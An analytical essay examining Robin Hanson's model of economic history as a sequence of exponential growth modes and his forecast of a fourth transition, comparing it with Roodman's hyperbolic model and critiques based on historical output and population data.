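# Predicting a fourth growth transition from three past ones

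## The forecast and how it is derived from past growth

World economic output grew extremely slowly for most of human history and has grown fast only in the last few centuries. Historians usually identify two accelerations, one when farming began to spread about ten thousand years ago and one during the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made the main attempt to estimate whether and when another might follow, and how large it would be. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes economic history as three eras of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry), each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern holds once more, the world economy could move within about a century to doubling its output every couple of weeks, compared with about every two decades now.

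An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year, which makes it about 67 million times larger. Hanson himself calls suggestions of this kind "fantastic". The argument is worth a close look because it uses only a table of estimated output, a curve, and the assumption that the next change will be like the earlier ones.

### Growth, doubling times and two ways of forecasting

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, or population times average output per head. Hanson used a long series of GWP estimates from the Berkeley economist Brad De Long. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (De Long, 1998) puts GWP at $18.5 billion in the year 1 and about $41 trillion in 2000, both in 1990 prices. Between those dates, population rose 37-fold and output per head rose 60-fold, so GWP rose about 2,200-fold. Most of the gain per head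 came after 1800. Before then, GWP growth was mostly population growth.

A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. This doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. A growth mode is a long period in which world output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. A growth transition is the change from one mode to a faster one, and its speed-up factor is the old doubling time divided by the new one. If output doubled every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, the speed-up factor is 60.

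Hyperbolic growth has no fixed doubling time, because the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. Suppose an economy of size 1 grows at 1% a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, to 2% at size 2 and 4% at size 4. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years, when the curve reaches infinity. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the general case as dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where y is output or population, s sets the pace and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. When B is zero, the equation gives ordinary exponential growth. When B is above zero, y reaches infinity in finite time. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and announced that it would become infinite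 on Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson's growth modes are a rival model, in which growth accelerates in steps rather than continuously.

His forecast is an example of an outside view, a prediction based on how similar past cases turned out, without tracing the causes at work in the case itself. An inside view starts from those causes. Suppose a builder estimates ten weeks for a kitchen renovation by adding up the jobs involved, but the firm's last twenty kitchens took sixteen weeks on average. The ten-week estimate is the inside view, and the sixteen-week average is the outside view. The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the past cases the builder treats as similar to the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people predict more accurately when they supplement an inside view with an outside view.

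The two views are much further apart for the world economy than the ten and sixteen weeks in the builder's case. Roodman sketches an inside view in which population growth slows to 0.7% a year or less by 2100 and output per head in the leading countries keeps rising at about 1.7%. Total growth then settles at 2.5% a year or less, so output takes at least 28 years to double. His own outside view fits a smooth curve to the last twelve thousand years and projects that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. He does not believe this will literally happen, but he thinks the conflict between the views is informative. He is also cautious about how far the psychological evidence applies. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Roodman wrote that such outside perspectives can reduce ignorance about the future,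 or "at least, the immediate future". A forecast of world growth over a century extends beyond that, and Hanson has only two or three past transitions to work from, compared with the builder's twenty kitchens.

Hanson also makes an inside-view argument. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson 2004) argued that the world pays about seventy percent of its income for human labor, so machines able to do almost everything people do would remove the main limit on growth. In this argument, the economy could then make workers as fast as it needed them. The historical forecast instead derives its two-week doubling time from past growth rates alone.

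### The data

No one kept accounts of world output in the Middle Ages or earlier, so De Long had to construct most of his series. For population, he used published estimates going back to one million BC. For output per head from 1820 on, he used the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures. Until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with an extra $1,165 of output per head. De Long used this relation to infer earlier output per head from population growth. His output figures for the centuries before 1820 therefore contain no evidence about production beyond what was already in the population estimates.

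The population estimates are rough too. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose historical figures scholars widely use, wrote of the earlier periods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted by Roodman in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

De Long also adjusted his estimates for goods that did not exist in 1800, because standard price statistics miss their benefit. He reckoned that about three-quarters of present spending goes on such goods, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of output per head since 1800 by four. Hanson used this series, which De Long preferred. A factor of four is two doublings, so the adjustment accounts for about two of the roughly nine doublings that Hanson credits to industry.

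De Long's three oldest population figures all traced back to a single 1960 article, so Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Only two of the 54 points in the finished series fall before 10,000 BC, though that period makes up more than 99% of the time covered. Hanson relied on John Hawks and colleagues' reading of the genetic evidence, but they had said only that they could not reject exponential growth over that period, which is a much weaker claim than that it occurred. Years later, in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson described the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras as "pretty poor".

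### Two fits

Hanson assumed that each mode follows its own exponential curve and that world output at any date combines them. In the simpler version, output is their sum. For example, a large sector might start at 1,000 and double every century, while a small one starts at 1 and doubles every decade. For the first fifty years the small sector adds little to the total. Around year 111 it overtakes the large one, and soon afterwards the whole economy is growing at nearly the small sector's rate. On this account, a growth transition happens when a sector that was already growing fast becomes large enough to noticeably affect total growth.

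A sum of four exponentials matched the 54 points with an average error of 1.8% on Hanson's measure, against 10% for the best hyperbola he could fit. The doubling times were 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. The 230,000-year, 860-year and 15-year terms correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term, which dominates from 1730 to 1903, has no corresponding era, and Hanson suspected that it appeared only because the growth rate of a plain sum cannot change slowly enough to match the Industrial Revolution.

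So he tried a formula that allows transitions of any speed, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, which economists use to combine things that can partly replace each other. It combines two terms x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is the plain sum when a = 1. The growth rate of the combination is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, with y weighted by y^a / (x^a + y^a). The exponent a therefore controls how abruptly the faster-growing term takes over. For the change to farming, the best fit has a = 2.4, so farming already had 84% of the weight once it was twice the size of hunting. For the change to industry, a is only 0.094, so a twofold lead gives industry 52% of the weight and a lead of ten thousand to one gives it just 70%.

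Hanson preferred the fit that joined three terms in this way. The numbers come from his May 2000 revision, with the growth of animal brains added as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 | 8.9 |
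| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144 | over 9.2 |

The last column compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. The figure for industry is given as "more than" because the industrial mode had not ended when Hanson wrote.

The second fit is only slightly better statistically than the first. Both have eight free parameters, and the second lowers the average error from 1.8% to 1.7% and the total squared error by 8.5%. Its main advantage is that every term has a natural interpretation.

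No one has observed the 6.3-year doubling time. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. He explained the gap by saying that the world was in the middle of a long, slow transition, which is also why the table has industry taking over only in 2020, some two centuries after the first factories. The table's parameters imply a doubling time of about 14 years in 2000, 12.5 in 2020, and still about nine at the end of this century. Growth since then has been slower than the fit implies. By Roodman's figures, GWP took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, compared with about 13 in the fit.

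### From the fit to the forecast

A curve fitted to past growth does not predict a mode that has not begun. To make a forecast from the table, Hanson had to assume that something stays the same from one mode to the next. He assumed that two quantities, the speed-up factor and the number of times output doubles before the next mode arrives, are drawn anew for each mode from distributions that do not change over time. These distributions cannot be observed directly, but the values from past modes are a sample from them.

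The next mode's doubling time is then estimated by dividing industry's doubling time, 6.3 years or about 329 weeks, by the size of a past speed-up. The result is 1.3 weeks if the next speed-up equals the one from hunting to farming, 2.1 weeks if it equals the one from brains to hunting, and 2.3 weeks if it equals the one from farming to industry. Hanson remarked that this looks like "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

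The forecast is precise because its three speed-up factors happen to lie close together, which is true only in the second fit. The sum of four exponentials fits the same 54 points with nearly the same error, but its factors are roughly 150, 270, 15 and 4. The same procedure then gives next doubling times of 0.1, 0.05, 1 and 4 years, a range from under three weeks to four years. The forecast also changes if we keep three modes but replace the fitted 6.3 years with the observed 15, both as the starting point and in the last speed-up. It then becomes three weeks to three months. A three-month doubling time would still be a far greater change than the Industrial Revolution was in any comparable span, so the prediction of a dramatic change is much more robust than the specific figure of two weeks.

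The timing of the next transition is estimated from the number of doublings in each past mode, and the results are less neat. By 2000 industry had already produced more doublings than hunting or farming had, so if it had lasted only as many doublings as either of those, it would have ended in 1996 or 1976. Only the sixteen doublings of animal brains gave a date after 2000, which was 2072. Hanson also counted the doublings of each mode's own term during the period when it dominates, and this moved the dates to 2067, 2075 and, for brains, 2120. "Within the next century" is a fair summary of the dates that had not yet passed.

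In 2004, Hanson illustrated what it would be like to live through such a change by imagining a transition as gradual as the industrial one, starting from world growth of 6% in 2040. In his scenario, growth reaches 8% in 2042, which economists could just distinguish from an ordinary good year, then 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046.

Hanson's confidence in the forecast varies between texts. In the summary of May 2000, he concluded that the world economy "will likely see" an upheaval in its growth within a hundred years, if "one takes seriously" the model of history as a series of exponential modes and if the next transition is likely to resemble the old ones in its parameters. The later wording is only "could see", as quoted by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. In the abstract of December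 2000, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days. (His first announcement, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had said one month to four years.) The 2004 essay more boldly claims a "remarkably precise prediction" of seven to sixteen days. "Weakly suggests", the phrase in the research paper, fits the evidence better.

He also granted throughout that the economy might be close to fundamental limits, in which case no faster mode exists. He answered the complaint that the numbers are absurd by saying that equivalent forecasts made before farming or before industry would have looked just as absurd. That is a good reply to someone who rejects the forecast only because it is strange, but it doesn't support the forecast, since most absurd-looking forecasts are wrong.

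### Two transitions or three

Hanson's 2000 paper describes "at least three dramatic transitions" and four growth modes: the growth of animal brains, hunting, farming and industry. The fossil record suggests that the largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years from the first abundant animals onward. Hanson counts the beginning of human growth, two million years ago, as the end of that mode, which adds a third transition to the two between hunting, farming and industry.

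He counts the transitions differently elsewhere. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he called the next transition "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth". It is the third if only farming and industry count as precedents, and the fifth if the start of human growth and an earlier change from the expansion of the universe to the growth of brains are also included. In a count of three past transitions and a possible fourth, the past three are therefore brains to hunting, hunting to farming, and farming to industry.

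The oldest of these is odd because a speed-up factor is supposed to compare how fast the same thing grew before and after a change, and this one compares growth in the size of the largest brain with growth in the number of humans. Hanson conceded that the two are not directly comparable, because growth in brains is not obviously growth in world product. He included it because an economy of human-like creatures could not arise until a land animal with hands and a large enough brain had evolved.

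Dropping the brain mode would not change the predicted doubling time, since that mode's value of 2.1 weeks lies between the other two. It would weaken the timing forecast more, because in the preferred fit, using the first way of counting doublings, the brain mode gives the only date that had not already passed. It would also reduce the number of precedents from three to two, a large loss for such a small sample.

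### What the inference assumes

Set out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. The growth modes are real. World output did grow in a few long stretches at nearly constant rates, and the choice of curve did not put the stretches there.
2. The similarities between the modes are no accident. Speed-ups of about 150, 246 and 144, and seven to nine doublings of output per human mode, reflect something lasting about how economies change.
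3. The reference class is the right one. A coming transition would belong with the rise of farming and of industry, and perhaps of humanity, and Hanson has not left out past events that belong there equally.
4. The sample is large enough. Two or three cases say enough about the urns to support a forecast of the next draw.
5. The same process still operates. Whatever produced the earlier transitions can produce another, and no limit on growth stands in the way.

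Hanson's phrase "if one takes seriously" covers the first premise. The other four depend on his second condition, that a new transition is likely to resemble the old ones. Karnofsky, a sympathetic reader, finds the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, but he questions the second premise, saying there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed.

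Some premises matter more than others. If the first is false because growth accelerated smoothly all along, the two-week figure has no basis, though a great acceleration this century might still be likely, as Roodman's curve implies. If the sample is too small, a forecast is still possible, but with a much wider range. If the old process no longer operates, the historical series can't be used to predict a fourth transition. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. That would be the chance that the pattern gives good reason to expect a fourth transition on Hanson's terms. The transition could still happen for unrelated reasons.

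## Whether growth modes are in the record or in the model

Hanson's forecast compares growth modes with one another, so it depends on those modes existing in the historical record. Anyone can divide a rising curve into periods and name them. A period is a real growth mode if output grew at a roughly stable rate within it, if different methods date its end to about the same time, and if someone with only the earlier data could have described it and correctly predicted the growth that followed.

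The division of history into these eras predates Hanson's curve. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey, whose article supplied De Long's oldest population figures, drew a graph of human population with separate waves for toolmaking, farming and industry. As Roodman points out, the waves follow a roughly straight line, which on Deevey's axes means growth that goes to infinity around the present. The graph therefore suggested both discrete modes and smooth acceleration forty years before Hanson chose between them.

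### Three numbers for the hunting mode

The hunting mode has the weakest evidence. Its doubling time comes almost entirely from two population estimates, ten thousand people two million years ago and four million in 10,000 BC. That is 8.6 doublings in 1.99 million years, or one about every 230,000 years. The only numerical evidence that the rate was steady is one estimate in between, Hanson's half million people at 750,000 BC. An exponential through the two end points gives about 430,000 people at that date, which agrees well with his estimate.

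The middle point may well be a mistake. Roodman traced it to a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss, which assumes an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre. Their product is 9.65 million people, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss was quick to assume that the article contained an error. If the area and density are right, the population was more than twice as large in 750,000 BC as in 10,000 BC, and there was no steady growth between them. If the density is wrong, half a million might still be correct. The starting figure of ten thousand comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which living people descend, so it may leave out other humans alive at the time who left no descendants.

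Deevey's older population figures, which Hanson discarded, show growth speeding up within the supposed hunting mode. The population is 125,000 in one million BC, one million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC, so it doubles every 233,000 years over the first interval and every 158,000 over the second. These figures are no more reliable than the ones Hanson used, and Roodman kept them only because nobody had obviously improved on them. Whether hunters appear to have had one growth rate or a rising one therefore depends on which set of guesses we use.

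The length of the hunting era matters even more. If the expansion from ten thousand people began 200,000 years ago rather than two million, the same 8.6 doublings would take about 22,000 years each, and the speed-up from hunting to farming would be a factor of about 24 instead of 246. The later start is only an illustration, but the population data don't rule it out.

### Five thousand years of farming

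Farming has much more data, so it allows a better test. Roodman built his own GWP series from Angus Maddison's income estimates and McEvedy and Jones's population figures, leaving out De Long's adjustments. The doubling times in the table follow from his figures.

| Period | Years for world output to double |
|---|---|
| 4000–1000 BC | 1,020 |
| 1000–200 BC | 480 |
| 200 BC–AD 1000 | 1,530 |
| 1000–1200 | 280 |
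| 1200–1400 | output fell by 4% |
| 1400–1700 | 280 |
| 1700–1820 | 130 |
| 1820–1870 | 80 |
| 1870–1913 | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 39 |
| 1950–1970 | 15 |
| 1970–2000 | 21 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 |

Over very long spans, farming does look like a mode. Output doubled every 840 years on average between 4000 BC and AD 1, and every 830 years between AD 1 and 1500, both close to Hanson's figure of 909 years. Output grew about 95-fold over the whole period with no lasting rise in its growth rate. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy, it would have been about 95 times higher at the end than at the start. I think this is the best evidence for modes in the series.

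Growth is steady only in the averages, though. Within the farming era the doubling time ranges from under 300 years to over 1,500, and for some centuries output did not grow at all. Stopping at 1400 instead of 1500 also lengthens the second average from 830 years to about 1,100. Hanson saw these swings in his own data and attributed most of his model's errors to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Others have treated some of these swings as the main events. According to Roodman, François Meyer was perhaps the first to propose a law of acceleration in human history, in 1947, and he based it on four upswings, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The middle two, which are not on Hanson's list, fall in the periods of fast growth from 1000 to 200 BC and from AD 1000 to 1200.

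Errors in the underlying estimates carry over into all of these rates. HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use, puts the uncertainty of its population figures at 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC. If output in AD 1 was 1.5 times the figure in the series, the average doubling time from then to 1700 rises from about 730 years to 970. If the series is too high by the same factor, the doubling time falls to 580. Errors of this size could hide a moderate acceleration within the farming era or create a false one. Published population totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures.

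The estimates of income per head are worse. De Long inferred income from its modern relation to population growth. Roodman objects that De Long took this relation from a period when people were escaping the Malthusian equilibrium, in which population growth absorbs any gain in output, and applied it to the long period when that equilibrium still held. Maddison's later estimates for the same centuries show income falling slightly from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a rise from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years, then hardly any change, reaching $512 by 1500. The two series disagree about when the growth happened, and a test for growth modes depends on that timing.

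Roodman's series also contains some invented values. Maddison gives income for only a few dates, and Roodman assumes that between them it rose and fell with population. This makes income drop between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

### When did industry begin?

The data for the Industrial Revolution are much better, but the break is hard to locate. Of Hanson's two fits, the plain sum of exponentials has breaks in 1730 and 1903, with the unexplained 58-year mode between them. Hanson reports that leaving out that mode, which reduces the sum to three terms, makes the fit visibly much worse. His preferred fit has a single transition, in which industry becomes dominant in 2020. The number of transitions therefore depends on the formula that joins the modes.

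The preferred fit also describes a very slow change to industry. Under Hanson's parameters, industry's weight in total growth reaches 10% around 1806 and will not reach 90% until about 2234. Those 430 years equal 68 doublings at industry's doubling time of 6.3 years. By the same measure, farming replaced hunting in about 2,400 years, which is fewer than three doublings at farming's rate. The change to industry might reasonably be called a gradual drift, and only the change to farming looks like a break between two modes.

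Hanson noticed that if industry took over only in 2020, much of the economy outside agriculture must have belonged to the "old" mode until then, so the names "farming" and "industry" no longer describe what the model's terms contain. Also, if a new mode arrives within a century, it will replace industry before the world economy has ever grown at industry's supposed rate. Hanson gets his two-week doubling time by dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time, so his forecast would then rest on a growth rate the economy never reached.

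Hanson looked for a sign of the industrial mode outside the output data. He reasoned that the new sector should have been growing at its later rate before it was large enough to affect total output, and he found a candidate in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. This is the right kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on the fitted curve. But the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so some measure of science had a good chance of matching the industrial growth rate. Hanson says the coincidence supports the idea "only weakly".

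De Long's correction for new goods also helps create a break in the series at 1800, because it raises growth only after that date. Spread evenly over two centuries, the extra factor of four adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Roodman declined to use the correction because the quality and variety of goods also improved between 800 and 1800.

Hanson's best test of whether the modes could have been described beforehand was to refit both models to the data up to 1900 and compare their predictions for the twentieth century with what happened. Output rose 37-fold in his series. The plain sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The preferred fit predicted only 22-fold, because it put the date of industry's dominance at about 2060 instead of 2020, but its doubling time for industry was almost the same, 6.4 years against 6.3.

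That success is real, with two qualifications. First, De Long's correction contributes about a factor of two to the 37-fold rise if it is spread evenly, and because it also raises nineteenth-century growth, the model could learn it from the earlier data and project it forward. Second, the plain sum predicted better than the preferred fit, and growth since 2000 again favours it. GWP took 19 years to double after 2000, or about 16 if we keep adding De Long's 0.7 points, compared with 15 for the plain sum and 13 for the preferred fit. However, the plain sum has the unexplained mode and gives a wide range of forecasts. The "remarkably precise" figure of about two weeks comes from the preferred fit.

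### The smooth alternative

In the rival account, there are no modes, and growth accelerates because a larger economy grows faster. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued in 1960 that a population should grow exponentially if its members don't affect each other. Two separate groups that each grow at 1% a year still grow at 1% combined. People do affect each other, by competing for resources and copying each other's inventions, so the growth rate should depend on the size of the population.

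The economist Michael Kremer gave the idea a firmer basis in 1993. In his model, more people produce more technology, technology raises output, and population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence. As Roodman describes it, Kremer then tested whether the size of the population at each date predicted its growth until the next. The scale effect is B in the hyperbolic equation, and if B is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Using population data up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

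Roodman adds decay and chance to this equation:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here Y is GWP. The term with s represents growth from reinvested output, and δ allows for depreciation. The last term adds a random shock at every moment, and σ sets its size. Shocks affect later growth, so a plague or a late invention changes the whole path that follows. The model has four parameters. Roodman chose the form of the random term because it makes the equation solvable.

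His preferred estimate uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019, with only one observation per decade after 1950. It gives a scale effect of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 47%. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Changing the data moves this date less than one might expect. Using annual figures after 1950 gives 2073, and including Deevey's three oldest points gives 2041. Shifting all the estimates up or down by HYDE's uncertainty moves it only to 2043 or 2050. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reached a similar scale effect, between 0.5 and 0.75, from De Long's series without the correction for new goods. This supports his estimate only modestly, since the underlying population estimates are largely the same.

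The model does badly outside the case Roodman built it for. When he includes the data back to one million BC, it gives a 98% chance that humanity, starting from that date, would never have taken off. When he applies it to income per head, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BC. Roodman attributes some of this to the model's single variable, which cannot represent thousands of years in which population grew while income per head barely changed.

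Even for GWP since 10,000 BC, the model fits less well than one line in the abstract of Roodman's paper might suggest. Roodman writes there that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted distributions. If the observations were independent draws from those distributions, only a fifth of them should fall in that range. But the simulations all start in 10,000 BC, and successive points in one history are far from independent, because a path near the middle in one century will usually be near it in the next. The clustering therefore doesn't show that the model fits well, though it isn't an obvious fault either, and Roodman tests the fit in another way.

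Roodman uses the model to predict each observation from the one before it, then records the percentile of the predicted distribution at which the actual value fell. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each should be unrelated to the last. They pass the test for even spread (p = 0.489), although Roodman warns that this may be only because the sample has just 35 observations. They fail the test for independence (p = 0.007). The percentiles for 1820, 1870 and 1913 climb steadily, and those from 1960 onwards fall steadily. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than a smooth curve predicts, and recent growth has been slower.

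### Growth since 1960

The recent slowdown is the largest problem for smooth acceleration. With Roodman's estimates, his equation gives expected growth of about 2.2% a year for a world economy the size it was in 1960, 4.9% for its size in 2000 and 7.1% for its size in 2019. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3.6% in the 2010s. The model's expected growth was too low at first, but since about 1980 it has been too high by a widening margin.

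AI Impacts shows that the trend's projected date for infinite output depends on the period used to extrapolate it. Growth between AD 1 and 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, and growth between 500 and 1000 gives about 2100. Growth between 1300 and 1950 gives the late twentieth century, but output did not become infinite then. AI Impacts also finds that acceleration has reversed over the last fifty years.

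A plausible explanation is that Kremer's feedback loop runs through population, and since the 1960s people in most countries have chosen to have fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer produces more people. If so, the hyperbola can still describe the past, but it should not be extended into the future unless something else replaces population in the loop. AI Impacts similarly notes that it is unclear whether the old acceleration came from the size of the economy or the size of the population, and that a lasting slowdown is likely if it came from population.

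The slowdown fits modes more easily, since a mode is supposed to have a constant rate. The best example of a stable rate in the industrial era is American output per head, which Roodman notes has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. But Hanson's modes describe total output, and American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so total growth slowed considerably. In Britain, which led the Industrial Revolution, even output per head accelerated, roughly doubling in the nineteenth century and rising fivefold in the twentieth. The preferred fit also fails here, because in it world growth is still speeding up.

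### Why the better fit proves little

On its face, Hanson's own comparison decisively favors the modes. Their average errors are 1.7% and 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004.

Hanson's models have eight free parameters, which can match a great deal of noise. This is the usual objection to them, but it doesn't explain why their error is 1.8% when a hyperbola's is 10%. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, penalizes each extra parameter. A hyperbola has three parameters, so with 54 data points the penalty for the other five is about 20 points, while the smaller error improves the score by roughly 185. If the errors at different dates were independent, Hanson's models would score far better.

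The 54 points are not independent, as Hanson's remark about long fluctuations implies. When output is above the curve in one century, it is usually above it in the next, so the points contain far less information than 54 separate measurements would. Hanson also fitted both curves to output as a function of the date, which is a particular problem for a hyperbola. With a scale effect of 1, moving the date of infinity from 2004 to 2014 divides the curve's value in 2000 by 3.5. If a series of plagues had delayed growth by ten years, a hyperbola could perfectly describe how growth works and still fit the later data badly. Roodman's method avoids this problem by predicting each observation from the previous one.

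Roodman's results do not establish that growth was smooth, either. His test overwhelmingly rejects exponential growth at one constant rate for the entire period, but Hanson never proposed a single rate. A fair comparison would fit both models to the data up to a given century, then score each by the probability it gave to what happened in the next. Hanson's model would first need a rule for when new modes begin, since a curve fitted to two modes cannot predict a third.

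Another useful experiment would be to generate artificial histories from Roodman's equation, which contains no modes, and fit Hanson's formula to each. If three or four exponentials match these histories about as well as they match the real one, the close fit to real history is no evidence that modes exist.

Fitting modes to a smooth hyperbola might produce even the regularities in Hanson's table, because a hyperbola looks the same at every scale. Suppose the scale effect is 0.9 and we cut the curve into pieces that each contain eight doublings of output. Growth will be about 147 times faster in each piece than at the same point in the piece before, because 2 raised to the power 0.9 × 8 is about 147. Hanson found speed-ups of 246 and 144, with between seven and nine doublings per human mode. Dividing a smooth curve into roughly equal steps would also produce a similar speed-up from each step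 to the next. Roodman's lower scale effect of 0.55 gives a speed-up of only about 21 per eight doublings, so the match isn't exact, but the apparent similarity between modes could still come from a smooth curve.

### England between two modes

World totals mix countries that changed at different times, which could blur a sharp break. The Industrial Revolution started in Britain and the Netherlands, spread through Europe and its offshoots, and reached Japan and others later. So a defender of growth modes can argue that each country switched quickly and only the world average changed gradually. England is the obvious place to check this, because it switched early and has good records.

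English output grew by an estimated 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, and by about 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. At 0.6%, output doubles every 116 years, which is nearly eight times faster than in Hanson's farming mode and nearly eight times slower than the 15-year doubling of the world economy in the late twentieth century. So for three hundred years, England grew at a rate that fits neither mode. Recovery from the Black Death explains part of this growth, but growth was also fast when measured from the peak before the plague to later peaks. Growth also varied within the second period. It was nearer 1% around 1781 and didn't pass 3% until the twentieth century.

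One could date the transition from the seventeenth century to after the Napoleonic Wars. English output per head turns upwards around the Civil War of the 1640s, which looks like a break, but total output does not, and the war may simply have disturbed a smoother trend. These figures make a sudden switch in England hard to defend. A gradual transition lasting two centuries or more remains possible, though it is difficult to say how that would differ from continuous acceleration.

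The spread of industry also can't explain the 6.3-year doubling time, which means growth of almost 12% a year. The leading economies have rarely sustained much more than 3%. Countries such as Japan and China grew faster for a few decades while catching up, and then Japan slowed down. If industry has a characteristic growth rate, it should appear in the countries that industrialized first, but they have grown much more slowly than 12% a year.

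The case for a break at the start of farming is stronger. Farming can support far more people per square kilometre than gathering, and total food is roughly the sum of what the two produce. If farmed food grows steadily and gathered food doesn't, the growth rate of the total must rise once farming supplies the larger part. This is a physical reason for a change of rate, whatever curve is fitted to the data. Garfinkel's essay also cites radiocarbon studies, which use the number of dated remains as a proxy for population, and these suggest that farming brought distinct accelerations in several regions. In discussing the essay, however, he put the chance that such data are useless for this question at about one in three. He was also unsure whether archaeologists had dated the start of intensive farming independently or had placed it where the population began to rise.

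### Garfinkel's critique and Roodman's answer

Garfinkel argued mainly against the hyperbolic account, which holds that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He concluded that the evidence does not support it, because estimates for the distant past are too poor and the sharp rise in growth in recent centuries can produce an apparent trend even if the earlier data show none. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation only to population data from before 1700, he got a scale effect between about −0.2 and 0.5. Zero, which means exponential growth, is well inside that range.

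Growth certainly sped up at some point after 10,000 BC, and this result does not show otherwise. In Roodman's series, output rose about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown more than 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, but it actually grew about 49-fold. No plausible error in the data could account for that difference. A single jump when farming spread would explain the speedup as well as a continuous rise in the growth rate would. Most of the statistical evidence that distinguishes a scale effect from a jump comes from the last three centuries, when growth accelerated under both accounts.

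Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong number. Kremer's theory has a scale effect of exactly 1, but any value above zero makes growth accelerate towards infinity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Garfinkel's range excludes 1 but only narrowly excludes 0.55, so the reply has some merit. Roodman also complained that most of the debate, including Hanson's paper, lacks an explicit account of the errors. Without one, any curve "fits" as long as we attribute its differences from the data to chance, and nobody can say how much better one curve fits than another.

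But he agreed with much of the critique. He thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. His model, fitted to the data up to 1700, gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of a result as high as the one for 1820, which is mild evidence against smooth growth. He also accepted that, with data this bad, we may not learn more from elaborate statistics than from careful verbal argument. His remaining objection to modes was theoretical. He had not seen a simple set of equations that generates episodes of growth, whereas the feedback between people and technology generates smooth acceleration directly.

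Garfinkel held no firm view on whether growth accelerated smoothly or came in distinct eras. He thought distinct eras at least comparably plausible, given how poor the long-run data are. The alternative to the hyperbola he found most likely was that growth in each pre-industrial era was irregular, with some rough upper limit on how fast a society of that kind could grow. Foragers can't accumulate much capital while moving around, and farming societies depended on muscle, wood and wind for energy. On this view, the eras would be real and have different ceilings, but they would not have characteristic growth rates. The ratio of one era's growth rate to another's would therefore depend on how close each society came to its limit. I think this fits the table of farming growth better than either curve does.

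### If there are no transitions to count

If growth has no discrete modes, Hanson has no sample of past speed-ups from which to predict the next one, and he cannot count doublings within a mode to estimate when it is due. He is left with a single relation between the size of the economy and its growth, with a scale effect estimated from one path through history.

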